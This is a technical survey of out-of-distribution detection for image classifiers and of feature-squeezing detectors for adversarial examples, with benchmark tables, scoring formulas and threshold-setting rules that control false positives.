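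A more elaborate version of the Mahalanobis detector can depend heavily on the examples used to tune it. It computes a distance at several layers and trains a small model to weight them, using examples of inputs it should reject. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, tested it on a vision transformer that classified CIFAR-100 images. With weights fitted on photographs of scenes, it separated other scene photographs from CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 99%. With weights fitted on pictures of house numbers, its AUROC on scenes was 3%, meaning it ranked almost every pair of scene and CIFAR-100 images the wrong way round. The MSP scored 84% on scenes without tuning. On an older convolutional network, the detector's AUROC on scenes was 99% with either set of tuning images.

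OpenOOD, a shared benchmark for OOD detectors, reduces advance information about the test data by tuning detectors on categories that don't appear in the final test. But for ImageNet classifiers, the tuning images come from the same collection as one of the test sets, which may still help ODIN and kNN slightly.

### Near and far OOD inputs

OpenOOD divides its tests into near-OOD and far-OOD inputs. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, near-OOD images are photographs of other objects, while far-OOD images include digits, textures and scenes. Zhang and colleagues found it hard to separate the two groups by meaning for ImageNet, which has a thousand varied classes, so they called a dataset "near" if detectors did poorly on it, which makes near-OOD inputs harder partly by definition.

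These are the AUROC figures for the main detectors. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 83.3% | 90.1% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| ODIN | 82.9% | 88.0% | 80.3% | 91.7% | 74.8% | 89.5% |
| Maximum logit | 87.5% | 91.1% | 82.9% | 91.1% | 76.5% | 89.6% |
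| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 82.5% | 90.9% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 61.9% | 74.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| kNN | 90.6% | 93.0% | 81.6% | 93.2% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.8% | 96.0% | 84.8% | 89.0% | not tested | not tested |

For near-OOD inputs, the MSP is hard to beat without retraining. On full ImageNet, the maximum logit leads it by only half a point, and kNN, the best alternative on CIFAR-10 that needs no retraining, falls five points behind it. For far-OOD inputs on ImageNet, the maximum logit leads the MSP by more than four points. Switching to the maximum logit requires no retraining or extra computation, so an operator concerned only with far-OOD inputs has little reason to keep the MSP on an ImageNet classifier.

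The strongest detector on this ImageNet classifier was ASH, which removes the weaker activations in a late layer, rescales the rest and computes an energy score. It reached 78.2% on near-OOD and 95.7% on far-OOD inputs. But Zhang and colleagues found that it performed significantly worse on vision transformers. They suspect that most detectors of this type suit the convolutional networks they were developed on.

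How well a detector works depends partly on how the network was trained, even when the architecture stays the same. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their ImageNet training. The particular pairing of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either the network or the detector alone. The MSP ranked low on average. SCALE, a relative of ASH, ranked first, but its results varied widely across networks.

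More accurate classifiers were not reliably better at detection. AUROC rose with accuracy until accuracy reached about 76%, the level of the standard ResNet-50, and then declined slightly. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to training techniques such as blending pairs of images, which narrow the range of the largest logits and make legitimate and OOD inputs overlap more. They recommend distance-based or similar statistical detectors for networks trained this way.

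In all these tests, the legitimate inputs are clean images much like the training data. Zhang and colleagues also ran a harder test that counts corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the trained classes as legitimate. The MSP's AUROC on ImageNet fell from 76.0% to 60.8% for near-OOD inputs and from 85.2% to 72.3% for far-OOD inputs. Most other detectors also lost more than ten points on near-OOD inputs. A detector chosen on clean images may therefore reject many blurred photographs that the classifier would label correctly.

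### Large pretrained networks

Larger networks trained on more data have not solved near-OOD detection. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a test from 655 mislabeled images in ImageNet's validation set that show something outside all thousand classes. One image, labeled "electric ray", shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish. The people who assembled ImageNet accepted these images as members of a trained class, so they are unusually close to the training data.

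The table gives the detection rate at a 5% false positive rate, followed by the AUROC, for three classifiers. ResNet-50 is the oldest, and EVA02-L and DINOv3-7B were trained on much larger image collections. DINOv3-7B has 6.7 billion parameters.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | EVA02-L | DINOv3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 14.2% / 71.8% | 29.5% / 74.4% | 19.8% / 75.3% |
| Maximum logit | 13.0% / 71.8% | 32.2% / 72.0% | 28.4% / 79.4% |
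| Energy | 11.1% / 71.5% | 32.8% / 68.9% | 29.2% / 79.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 9.0% / 61.5% | 33.3% / 83.3% | 7.0% / 70.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 19.8% / 74.2% | 35.0% / 84.2% | 35.6% / 80.6% |
| kNN | 8.5% / 54.1% | 24.7% / 78.3% | 16.0% / 73.7% |

Relative Mahalanobis++ scales every feature vector to the same length and subtracts the input's distance to the training data as a whole. These changes make an erratic detector the best of the six on all three networks, but it still misses nearly two-thirds of the OOD images at best.

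The results for EVA02-L also show why an operator should not rely on AUROC alone. Energy has a lower AUROC than the MSP but detects more OOD images at a 5% false positive rate. The two measures can rank the scores differently because AUROC also includes thresholds that would reject too many legitimate inputs for practical use.

On four of the eight classifiers that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested, ASH caught less than 5% of the OOD images, which is worse than rejecting 5% of all inputs at random. The MSP caught at least 14% on all eight. It is rarely the best detector on a new network, but it is less likely than ASH to fail completely.

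Difficulty varies widely between datasets. With the best detector for each test, EVA02-L caught 98.8% of plant photographs, 83.1% of images in NINCO (a hand-checked OOD collection) and 35.0% of the mislabelled ImageNet images. The result on plant photographs is therefore a poor guide to how the same system would handle mislabelled images.

#### Vision-language models

A vision-language model such as CLIP learns to match images with text, so it can classify images without training on the particular classes. It compares an image with the name of each class and applies softmax to the similarities. The largest probability serves as an MSP. Rozumnyi and colleagues divide the similarities by 0.01 before softmax, so a difference of 0.03 in similarity becomes a gap of 3 between logits.

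This MSP caught an average of 20% of the mislabelled ImageNet images across eight vision-language models, again at a 5% false positive rate. It caught 39% of the images in NINCO. Using text gives the designer another option, however, which is to add names of things outside the trained classes. With A as the sum of exponentiated similarities to the class names, and B as the same sum for the added names, the score is

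s(x) = A / (A + B)

An image of a Denison barb should match the label "Denison barb" better than the label of any ImageNet fish, which makes B large and the score low.

The result depends largely on the choice of names. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked a language model for 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class, and the average detection rate rose to 41%. Names from a general dictionary, selected for being unlike the ImageNet classes, gave only 25%. On plant photographs, the dictionary names did better, detecting 99% compared with 60% for the close relatives. When the researchers supplied the correct names of the OOD objects, the average on the mislabelled images rose to 86%, so the models could recognise most of these objects, but only when given their names.

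*An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) argues that vision-language detectors are better than image-only ones. On the mislabelled ImageNet images, this holds only when the model has extra names to compare with the image. The best vision-language detection rate was 49% with those names and 28% without them, compared with 36% for the best image classifier.

### Catching ordinary mistakes as well

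A good OOD detector can be nearly useless for finding the classifier's mistakes on legitimate inputs. Krumpl and colleagues measured both abilities across their 56 networks. The MSP separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of about 85%, compared with 63% for kNN. Gram, which checks activation patterns in many layers, ranked second for OOD detection but scored 50% at separating correct from incorrect predictions, the same as guessing.

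The MSP scores lower on OOD benchmarks partly because it is good at finding mistakes, and these benchmarks count rejecting a misclassified legitimate image as an error. When Krumpl and colleagues used only correctly classified images as the legitimate inputs, the MSP's AUROC was 90.7%, slightly above kNN's 89.1%. When they used only misclassified images, the MSP's AUROC fell to 67.7%, while kNN's fell only to 84.0%. Much of the MSP's disadvantage in OOD rankings therefore comes from rejecting images the classifier got wrong, which is useful in a system meant to avoid wrong answers.

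Jaeger and colleagues tested detectors on all sources of classification failure together and similarly found that a plain softmax score was best overall.

Capelli and colleagues tried to handle mistakes and OOD inputs with one score drawn from many layers. Their method, MACS, works as follows:

1. Compress the activations at each chosen layer into a short vector.
2. Group the vectors from the training data into clusters, and record how often each class appears in each cluster.
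3. For a new input, use its cluster memberships to estimate the class probabilities at every layer. Together these estimates form a map of how the classification develops through the network.
4. Compare this map with the typical map for the predicted class, built from training examples that the classifier labelled correctly and confidently. The score is the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for a perfect match.

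A low score means the network processed the input in an unusual way, even if the final probability is high. The method needs no OOD examples and doesn't change the classifier.

MACS improved only modestly on the MSP. For OOD scenes, it raised the AUROC from 84% to 88% on the vision transformer and from 84% to 85% on the convolutional network. For house numbers, its AUROC matched the MSP's on the transformer and was one point lower on the convolutional network. For mistakes on CIFAR-100, it did worse on both networks, with AUROCs of 87% and 83% against 90% and 87% for the MSP. At a threshold that accepted 95% of correct predictions, though, MACS accepted slightly fewer mistakes, 55% against 57% on the transformer. These results make it hard to justify analysing 25 layers if the aim is only to catch mistakes and natural OOD inputs.

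Capelli and colleagues also applied feature squeezing to OOD detection, which it was not designed for. It beat the MSP in three of four comparisons, including 94% against 90% for house numbers on the transformer, but was worse at finding mistakes.

### Does a classifier answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that refining these scores cannot make them reliable OOD detectors. A classifier learns only the features that distinguish its classes. The MSP therefore measures whether the label is uncertain, and a feature distance measures whether the input's features are unusual. Neither directly measures whether the input comes from a different source.

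In one experiment, a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks was then shown dogs. Training did not require the network to separate dogs from cats, so their features overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 54%. Any score computed from the same features, including the logits, has the same problem.

Label uncertainty can also mislead when the features are informative. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a classifier rightly has low confidence in any one label. Scores based on logits separated these photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%. The opposite error occurred with photographs of striped textures. They belong to no ImageNet class, but the classifiers were about as confident on them as on ordinary images.

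Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on labelled features from both legitimate and OOD images to find out how much of the error came from the features. A real detector couldn't be trained this way, because the OOD examples wouldn't be available. The classifier still made errors, which the researchers treat as a lower limit on the error of any detector that uses those features. They then restricted the Mahalanobis detector to the directions in feature space that best revealed a particular OOD dataset. Its AUROC rose by more than ten points on average, but the directions that helped with one dataset made detection worse on others. The features often contain useful information, but choosing which part to use requires knowing what kind of OOD input to expect.

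The common remedies run into the same difficulty:

- Combining the MSP with a Mahalanobis distance helped on some datasets and networks but not consistently.
- Bayesian methods measure uncertainty about the network's own weights. This uncertainty shrinks as legitimate training data accumulate, but OOD inputs don't become any rarer.
- An extra "none of these" class works for inputs similar to its training examples. A network that learned keyboards, porcupines and an "other" class made up of cups and skyscrapers rejected bottles and cans, but not hamsters.
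- Larger networks learn more distinguishing features, but slowly. The largest one tested, trained on internet-scale data, still had an error of over 5% that Li and colleagues attribute to features shared by legitimate and OOD images.

Estimating how common an input is in the training data also leaves out how common it is among OOD inputs, even though this approach seems more direct. Suppose legitimate inputs follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values −2 and 2 are equally rare among legitimate inputs. But 2 is about seven times more common among OOD inputs than among legitimate ones, while −2 is about 400 times less common. Telling the two cases apart requires some knowledge of the OOD distribution.

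This argument convincingly limits what we can expect of a detector, but it doesn't show that the MSP is useless. Li and colleagues themselves describe it as highly competitive with later methods. It reaches an AUROC of 85% to 90% on far-OOD images because unfamiliar inputs often do come with uncertainty about the label. If the purpose is to avoid wrong labels, that uncertainty is the right thing to measure. Rejecting a photograph with two plausible labels is an error for a novelty detector, but it may be sensible for a system that passes doubtful cases to a person.

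Language classifiers show the same difference between the two purposes. Li and colleagues tested a model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96% accurate on familiar data, but at a 5% false positive rate its uncertainty scores detected less than 5% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a different collection, and less than 8% of those from QNLI, which pairs questions with text. SNLI uses the same three labels, so accepting its sentence pairs may be harmless where the model still classifies them correctly. QNLI is a different task, so accepting its inputs is a clear failure. The MSP may therefore fail to detect an unfamiliar kind of question, even though Plaut and colleagues found that it can rank chat models' multiple-choice answers by correctness.

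The evidence for similar detectors is even weaker outside classification. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every detector that did not use OOD examples had a median AUROC within one percentage point of chance.

Some apparent failures come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark that included one of the training classes in its OOD set. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 33% to 91%. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared eleven popular OOD datasets with samples from which other researchers had removed every image containing an ImageNet object. On average, the best detector missed 23% of OOD images in the original datasets and 12% in the cleaned samples.

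An operator can learn more from a small, carefully checked sample of the inputs the system is likely to receive than from a detector's rank on a public benchmark. Rozumnyi and colleagues calculate that with 655 OOD images, the margin of error on the detection rate is less than four percentage points. That is precise enough to reveal a gap like the one on DINOv3-7B, where the MSP caught 20% of the images and the maximum logit caught 28%.

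## Building a feature-squeezing detector and setting its threshold

Feature squeezing runs the classifier on the input and on one or more coarsened copies, then scores the input by how much the predicted probabilities change. ODIN also alters the input before scoring it, but it uses the classifier's gradient, whereas a squeezer is a fixed transformation that doesn't use the classifier.

Xu and colleagues observe that images contain far more detail than anyone needs to recognise what they show, and that attackers can exploit the extra detail. A squeezer removes some of that detail, so many slightly different images become the same image. For detection to work, squeezing has to undo most adversarial changes while barely changing the predictions for legitimate images.

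### Rounding the colours

Most digital images store each brightness value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels. A colour image has three such values per pixel, for red, green and blue. To reduce the depth to i bits, the squeezer takes each value x between 0 and 1, multiplies it by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds to the nearest whole number and divides back:

squeezed x = round(x · (2ⁱ − 1)) / (2ⁱ − 1)

At 4 bits the multiplier is 15. Values of 0.52 and 0.54 become 7.8 and 8.1, which both round to 8 and end up as 0.533, so the difference disappears. But 0.56 and 0.57 become 8.4 and 8.55, which round to 8 and 9 and end up as 0.533 and 0.600, so rounding increases the difference from 0.01 to 0.067.

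Rounding either removes a change smaller than the gap between levels or enlarges it to a full step, depending on where the pixel started. Suppose pixel values are spread evenly between the levels and an attack raises every pixel by 0.008. At 4 bits, about 12% of pixels cross a rounding boundary and change by 0.067 each, so the average change is still 0.008. Rounding therefore breaks up the attacker's pattern more than it shrinks it, and some attacks still work.

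Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, measured a similar effect inside a network. They compared the first layer's activations on clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images, with and without rounding the activations to 3 bits. Rounding brought the two sets closer together when the attack was small, but pushed them further apart once ε exceeded 3 on the 0 to 255 scale. They accept that rounding pixels instead can be an effective defence.

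This squeezer works especially well on handwritten digits. Reducing MNIST to 1 bit turns every pixel black or white, with the cutoff at 0.5. Most pixels are already close to 0 or 1, and an attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.3 can't move one across the cutoff if it started below 0.2 or above 0.8. The classifier's accuracy on untouched digits fell only from 99.43% to 99.33%. Colour photographs lose much more, because 1 bit per channel leaves only 8 of the original 16.8 million colours. People can hardly tell a photograph at 4 bits per channel from the original, but below 4 bits the loss becomes visible.

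Software that offers "feature squeezing" may not include a detector, so its documentation is worth checking. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of a programming library, uses the term only for reducing an image's bit depth before classification. This method doesn't compare predictions on the original and squeezed images or reject any inputs. The library's formula also rounds down instead of to the nearest level, so at 1 bit every pixel that isn't pure white turns black.

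### Smoothing the image

A median filter slides a small window over the image and replaces each pixel with the median of the values in the window. Xu and colleagues mostly use a 2 × 2 window with the pixel in its lower right corner, and mirror the image at its edges to fill the window there. A 2 × 2 window has two middle values, and the filter takes the larger. A window containing 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 gives 0.1, so a single bright pixel disappears. Two bright pixels in the same window survive, because the larger middle value is then 0.9. A 3 × 3 window takes the fifth of nine values and can remove up to four altered pixels, but it also removes more of the image's detail.

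Median filters are a standard way to remove "salt-and-pepper" noise (scattered black and white pixels), and L0 attacks produce very similar noise. On CIFAR-10, the L0 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) altered about 2% of the pixels, and the largest change in each image averaged 0.65. Rounding does little to remove changes that large.

Non-local means smoothing compares the patch around each pixel with other patches in a large search window, then replaces the pixel with a weighted average in which the most similar patches count most. Averaging cancels zero-mean noise, and edges stay sharp because similar patches contain the same edge. The label "13-3-2" means a 13 × 13 search window, 3 × 3 patches and a filter strength of 2. Xu and colleagues don't use this filter on MNIST, where similar patches are hard to find.

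The table gives the classifier's accuracy after squeezing, on attacked and on legitimate images. The targeted attacks here (CW and JSMA) aim for the next class in the list. Without squeezing, accuracy on attacked images isn't always zero because some attacks fail.

| Squeezer | FGSM | BIM | CW L∞ | CW L2 | CW L0 | JSMA | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, none | 54% | 9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27% | 99.4% |
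| MNIST, 1-bit | 92% | 87% | 100% | 83% | 0% | 50% | 99.3% |
| MNIST, median 2 × 2 | 61% | 16% | 70% | 51% | 39% | 62% | 99.3% |
| MNIST, median 3 × 3 | 59% | 14% | 43% | 51% | 67% | 82% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10, none | 15% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 5-bit | 17% | 13% | 12% | 40% | 0% | 21% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 4-bit | 21% | 29% | 69% | 84% | 7% | 23% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10, median 2 × 2 | 38% | 56% | 84% | 87% | 88% | 84% | 89.3% |
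| CIFAR-10, non-local 11-3-4 | 27% | 46% | 80% | 84% | 11% | 44% | 91.2% |

On MNIST, rounding undoes attacks that spread small changes over many pixels, while the median filter undoes attacks that make large changes to a few. On CIFAR-10, the median filter does best against every attack in the table, but it reduces accuracy on legitimate photographs the most, by 5.5 percentage points. Non-local smoothing is nearly as good against the L2 and L∞ versions of CW but poor against the L0 attacks, perhaps because a patch with one greatly changed pixel has few close matches to average with.

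Classifying only the squeezed version of each image would be a weak defence. An attacker could submit an image whose pixels are all either 0.49 or 0.51. It looks uniformly grey to a person, but a 1-bit squeezer rounds it to whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose. A detector that compares the model's predictions before and after squeezing would catch this attack, because the model classifies the grey image and the black-and-white picture differently.

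Inputs other than images need other squeezers. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which lowering the audio sampling rate helped against hidden voice commands, and a proposal to correct the spelling of comments before running a toxicity filter. For images, saving as a low-quality JPEG is another option, but in tests by Kurakin and colleagues it undid at most 30% of successful FGSM examples.

### From two predictions to one score

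The score is the L1 distance between the two lists of probabilities. Writing pᵢ(x) for the probability of class i on the original input and pᵢ(s(x)) for its probability after squeezer s,

score(x) = |p₁(x) − p₁(s(x))| + … + |p_K(x) − p_K(s(x))|

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) for an image and (0.15, 0.83, 0.02) for its squeezed copy. The differences are 0.75, 0.75 and 0, so the score is 1.50. Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 detector has a threshold of 1.1402, so it would reject an image with this score. If the squeezed copy had given (0.60, 0.35, 0.05), the score would have been 0.30 + 0.27 + 0.03 = 0.60, and the detector would have accepted the image.

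The score is twice the amount of probability that squeezing moves from some classes to others. It is 0 if the predictions are identical and 2 if the classifier is certain of one class before squeezing and of another after it. With a threshold of 1.1402, the detector flags an input only if at least 57% of the probability moves.

Lin and colleagues describe feature squeezing with a simpler rule, which rejects the input whenever the predicted label changes. The two rules can disagree. A change from (0.55, 0.45) to (0.45, 0.55) flips the label but scores only 0.20. With ten classes, the top class can fall from 1.00 to 0.40 without changing the label if the remaining 0.60 is spread over the other nine, but this change scores 1.20.

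The detector measures only how much squeezing changes the classifier's output probabilities, so a squeezer can help detect an attack without restoring the correct label. After 1-bit rounding, the MNIST classifier still misclassified every digit altered by the L0 version of CW, but the rounding changed the probabilities enough to detect about 56% of those digits.

No single squeezer handles every attack, and an operator rarely knows which attack to expect. The joint detector therefore runs several squeezers and keeps the largest of their scores:

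joint score(x) = max(score₁(x), score₂(x), …)

The maximum comes from the squeezer that changes the prediction most, whether the image is adversarial or legitimate. For a legitimate image, this is the squeezer that does the most damage.

### Setting the threshold

Building the detector requires legitimate images but no adversarial ones:

1. Choose the squeezers and leave the trained classifier as it is.
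2. Run the classifier on held-out legitimate images and on every squeezed copy of them, and record the joint score of each image.
3. Set the threshold so that at most 5% of these scores exceed it.
4. Score each new image in the same way. Reject it if its score exceeds the threshold, and otherwise return the label predicted for the original, unsqueezed image.

*EvadeML-Zoo*, the code that accompanies the method, takes the list of squeezers, the distance measure and the target false positive rate as settings. Xu and colleagues chose a target of 5%. They considered maximising overall accuracy instead but rejected it because most real inputs are harmless.

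Since every squeezer has to meet the same 5% limit, its threshold shows how much it disturbs legitimate images. These are the results for single squeezers on CIFAR-10, with the detection rate taken over all eleven attacks:

| Squeezer | Threshold | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1-bit | 1.9997 | 1.3% |
| 3-bit | 1.7822 | 40.9% |
| 4-bit | 0.7930 | 44.6% |
| 5-bit | 0.3301 | 30.9% |
| Median 2 × 2 | 1.1296 | 83.6% |
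| Median 3 × 3 | 1.9431 | 48.6% |
| Non-local 13-3-2 | 0.2910 | 49.0% |
| Joint (5-bit, median 2 × 2, non-local 13-3-2) | 1.1402 | 84.5% |

At 1 bit, more than 5% of legitimate photographs score almost 2, so attacks have almost no room to score above the threshold. At 5 bits the threshold is low, but rounding changes the classifier's output too little on most adversarial examples. The 2 × 2 median filter falls between the two. It lowers the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points, so it must change the label of at least 5.5% of legitimate photographs. A detector limited to 5% false positives has to accept some of those photographs, which is why its threshold is above 1. On MNIST the same filter lowers accuracy by only 0.15 points, and the threshold is 0.0029. A fall in the top probability from 0.9999 to 0.9980 is then enough to reject an input.

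The joint detector applies one threshold to all its squeezers, and the most disruptive squeezer largely determines that threshold. On CIFAR-10 the joint threshold is almost the same as the median filter's and more than three times the 5-bit squeezer's. A score of 0.5 under 5-bit rounding exceeds the 5-bit squeezer's own threshold but not the joint one. This helps explain why the two extra squeezers add less than one percentage point to the median filter's detection rate. Xu and colleagues chose a single threshold for simplicity and expect separate ones to work better.

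A threshold is valid only for the classifier and set of squeezers it was chosen for. As with the MSP, an operator who retrains or recalibrates the classifier has to set a new threshold by repeating steps 2 and 3.

#### Allowing for chance

The ImageNet detector had a false positive rate of 8.3% on fresh images, well above the 5% target. With roughly 450 legitimate images to set the threshold and as many to check it, chance alone would usually move the rate by no more than about three points, which is slightly less than the gap here.

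Wan and Yang (2026), in *VoteAlign*, use a stricter rule that guards against an unlucky sample. The operator picks a maximum false positive rate α and an acceptable risk δ of exceeding it. With n legitimate scores sorted from lowest to highest, the threshold is the k-th score, where k is the smallest rank for which

Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) (1 − α)ⁱ αⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. The sum is the chance that at least k of n new scores would fall at or below the level exceeded by exactly a share α of all legitimate scores. With 500 images and both α and δ at 5%, the rule allows only 16 scores above the threshold, whereas the simple method allows 25. The higher threshold reduces detection somewhat but gives 95% assurance that the true false positive rate is at most 5%. Very low targets need a lot of data; for α = 0.1% at the same δ, the rule needs about 3,000 images to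 produce any threshold.

The guarantee holds only if future legitimate images come from the same source as the sample. Wan and Yang also set a squeezing threshold on ImageNet for a target false positive rate of 0.5%, then tested it on other collections. The false positive rate was 0.65% on photographs of food, 0.15% on textures and 0.45% on satellite images, or 13, 3 and 9 false alarms among the 2,000 test images in each collection. False positives therefore stayed fairly close to the target, but the detection rate did not carry over from ImageNet. It was 7% for food, 50% for textures and 39% for satellite images. An operator who looked only at legitimate images would not have seen this difference.

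### The tests against static attacks

Xu and colleagues tested the method on three classifiers: a seven-layer network for MNIST, a DenseNet for CIFAR-10 and a MobileNet (a small network designed for phones) for ImageNet. For each dataset, they took the first 100 test images that the classifier labelled correctly and attacked them in up to eleven ways. FGSM, BIM and DeepFool were untargeted. JSMA and the three versions of CW were each run twice, once targeting the next class in the list and once targeting the class the classifier scored as least likely. They adjusted the attacks to produce confident errors where they could, but did not adapt any of them to the detector.

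They added an equal number of legitimate images, set the threshold on half the data and measured results on the other half. DeepFool is missing for MNIST because it made the digits unrecognisable, and JSMA is missing for ImageNet because the computer ran out of memory. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the next class and the second for the least likely one.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
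|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezers | 1-bit, median 2 × 2 | 5-bit, median 2 × 2, non-local 13-3-2 | 5-bit, median 2 × 2, non-local 11-3-4 |
| Threshold | 0.0029 | 1.1402 | 1.2128 |
| False positive rate | 4.0% | 4.9% | 8.3% |
| Detection rate, all attacks | 98.2% | 84.5% | 85.9% |
| AUROC | 99.4% | 95.7% | 94.2% |
| FGSM | 100% | 21% | 43% |
| BIM | 98% | 55% | 64% |
| DeepFool | not tested | 77% | 79% |
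| CW L∞ | 100% / 100% | 98% / 100% | 98% / 100% |
| CW L2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 91% / 100% |
| CW L0 | 91% / 94% | 98% / 100% | 98% / 100% |
| JSMA | 100% / 100% | 84% / 88% | not tested |

The detector did best against CW, the most sophisticated attack in the set, and worst against FGSM, the simplest. The overall detection rates understate this weakness because six of the eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 are versions of CW. A real attacker would choose the attack that works, and FGSM fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier on 85% of images. The detector caught 21% of those successes, so about two-thirds of all FGSM attempts would both fool the classifier and go undetected. FGSM is also the fastest attack, taking 0.02 seconds per image compared with 225 seconds for the L∞ version of CW.

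Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM and BIM examples escape detection because these attacks make larger changes than the newer ones, while their squeezers suit small changes. Their measurements on CIFAR-10 support this for FGSM, which changed pixels by up to 0.016 and had an L2 distance of 0.86, but not for BIM. BIM's largest change was 0.008, against at least 0.012 for the L∞ version of CW, and its L2 distance was 0.37, against at least 0.45. The detector still caught only 55% of the BIM examples and nearly all of the CW ones. Confidence doesn't explain the pattern either, since BIM left the ImageNet classifier more confident in its wrong answers than CW did, but the CIFAR-10 classifier less confident. The researchers leave the question for future work.

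Each detection rate for a single attack comes from only about 25 to 55 images, because it counts only the successful adversarial examples in the half of the data kept for testing. A rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points with 50 images and about 20 points with 25. These margins cannot explain the difference between 21% and 98%, but they make comparisons between closer rates unreliable. The choice of squeezers also inflates the results. The threshold depends only on legitimate images, but Xu and colleagues tried several combinations of squeezers and kept the one that detected the most adversarial examples across these same attacks. The overall rates are therefore the best of several attempts, and a fair test would use attacks that were not used to choose the squeezers.

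#### Other static tests

*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) reports a retest of feature squeezing with new classifiers, almost the same squeezers and a 5% target for false positives. Against static attacks with full access to the classifier, the average detection rate was 94.6% on MNIST, close to the original result. It was only 43.9% on CIFAR-10, 35.1% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 28.6% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

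Much of the shortfall comes from larger changes to the image. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 74% of PGD examples at an L2 distance of 0.25 but 45% at 0.5. Under the L∞ distance, it caught 8% at ε = 8/255 and 0.2% at 16/255. Since the detector rejected 5.1% of legitimate photographs, an attacked image at 16/255 was about 25 times less likely to be rejected than a legitimate one. The attack had pushed these images so far into the wrong class that squeezing changed the model's predictions on them less than on ordinary photographs.

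Perturbation size doesn't fully explain these detection rates either. The detection rate for FGSM stayed at around a third as ε rose from 8/255 to 32/255. The detector caught only 56% of L∞ CW examples, compared with nearly all in the original test. The retest used an untargeted attack and a smaller, less accurate classifier, and either may have contributed to the drop. Squeezing also detected only 22% of examples on CIFAR-10 from an attack that shifts and rotates the whole image, as expected, since its filters only remove fine detail.

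In *KoALA*, Li and Shoukry (2025) attacked another CIFAR-10 classifier with a small L∞ change of 2/255. Feature squeezing detected 100% of the PGD examples, 14% of the CW examples and 5% of the FGSM examples. In the earlier results, CW was one of the easiest attacks to detect and PGD was almost never detected. The 85% figure therefore applies to particular classifiers and attacks, and an operator can't assume it for another system.

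### What a lower false positive rate costs

A false positive rate of 5% means rejecting one legitimate user in twenty, more than many services could accept. Xu and colleagues give an idea of how much detection suffers at a lower rate when they compare feature squeezing with MagNet, a detector that Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen introduced in *MagNet* (2017). MagNet uses autoencoders, networks trained on legitimate images to compress an image and reconstruct it. It rejects images that the autoencoders reconstruct badly, and it can also compare the classifier's predictions before and after reconstruction, much as feature squeezing does.

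For a fair comparison, Xu and colleagues raised their own thresholds until both detectors had the same false positive rate:

| Dataset | False positive rate | Feature squeezing | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.40% | 78.8% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.28% | 61.9% | 50.5% |

MagNet is clearly better on MNIST, and squeezing is better on CIFAR-10. MagNet also requires training on a whole dataset, while squeezing only needs a threshold. How squeezing compares with its own usual setting matters more to an operator than how it compares with MagNet. Cutting squeezing's false positive rate on CIFAR-10 from 4.9% to 1.28% reduced its detection rate from 84.5% to 61.9%. On MNIST, a cut from 4.0% to 0.40% reduced it from 98.2% to 78.8%.

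Wan and Yang tested squeezing at a much lower false-positive rate. They used CLIP to classify ImageNet photographs, set the threshold on 50,000 legitimate images with a target rate of 0.1%, and measured a rate of 0.079% on another 100,000. At that threshold, squeezing detected 21% of the adversarial examples made with 40 steps of PGD, 29% of those made with 100 steps and 37% of those from AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the classifier and attacks differ, but they come from a far larger sample.

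#### When attacks are rare

Such strict settings are necessary when few inputs are attacks. If 1 input in 1,000 is a successful adversarial example, a detector with a detection rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 5% catches 85 of the 100 attacks in 100,000 inputs. It also rejects 4,995 legitimate inputs, so only 1.7% of the inputs it rejects are attacks.

In general, if r is the share of inputs that are attacks, D the detection rate and F the false positive rate, then

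share of alarms that are real = rD / (rD + (1 − r)F)

The stricter CIFAR-10 setting, with a detection rate of 61.9% and a false positive rate of 1.28%, raises the share of alarms that are real to 4.6%, but it misses 38 of every 100 attacks instead of 15. For half of the alarms to be real at a detection rate of 85%, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.085%. Wan and Yang measured about that false positive rate, but at the detection rates they found, only between a fifth and a third of the alarms would be real.

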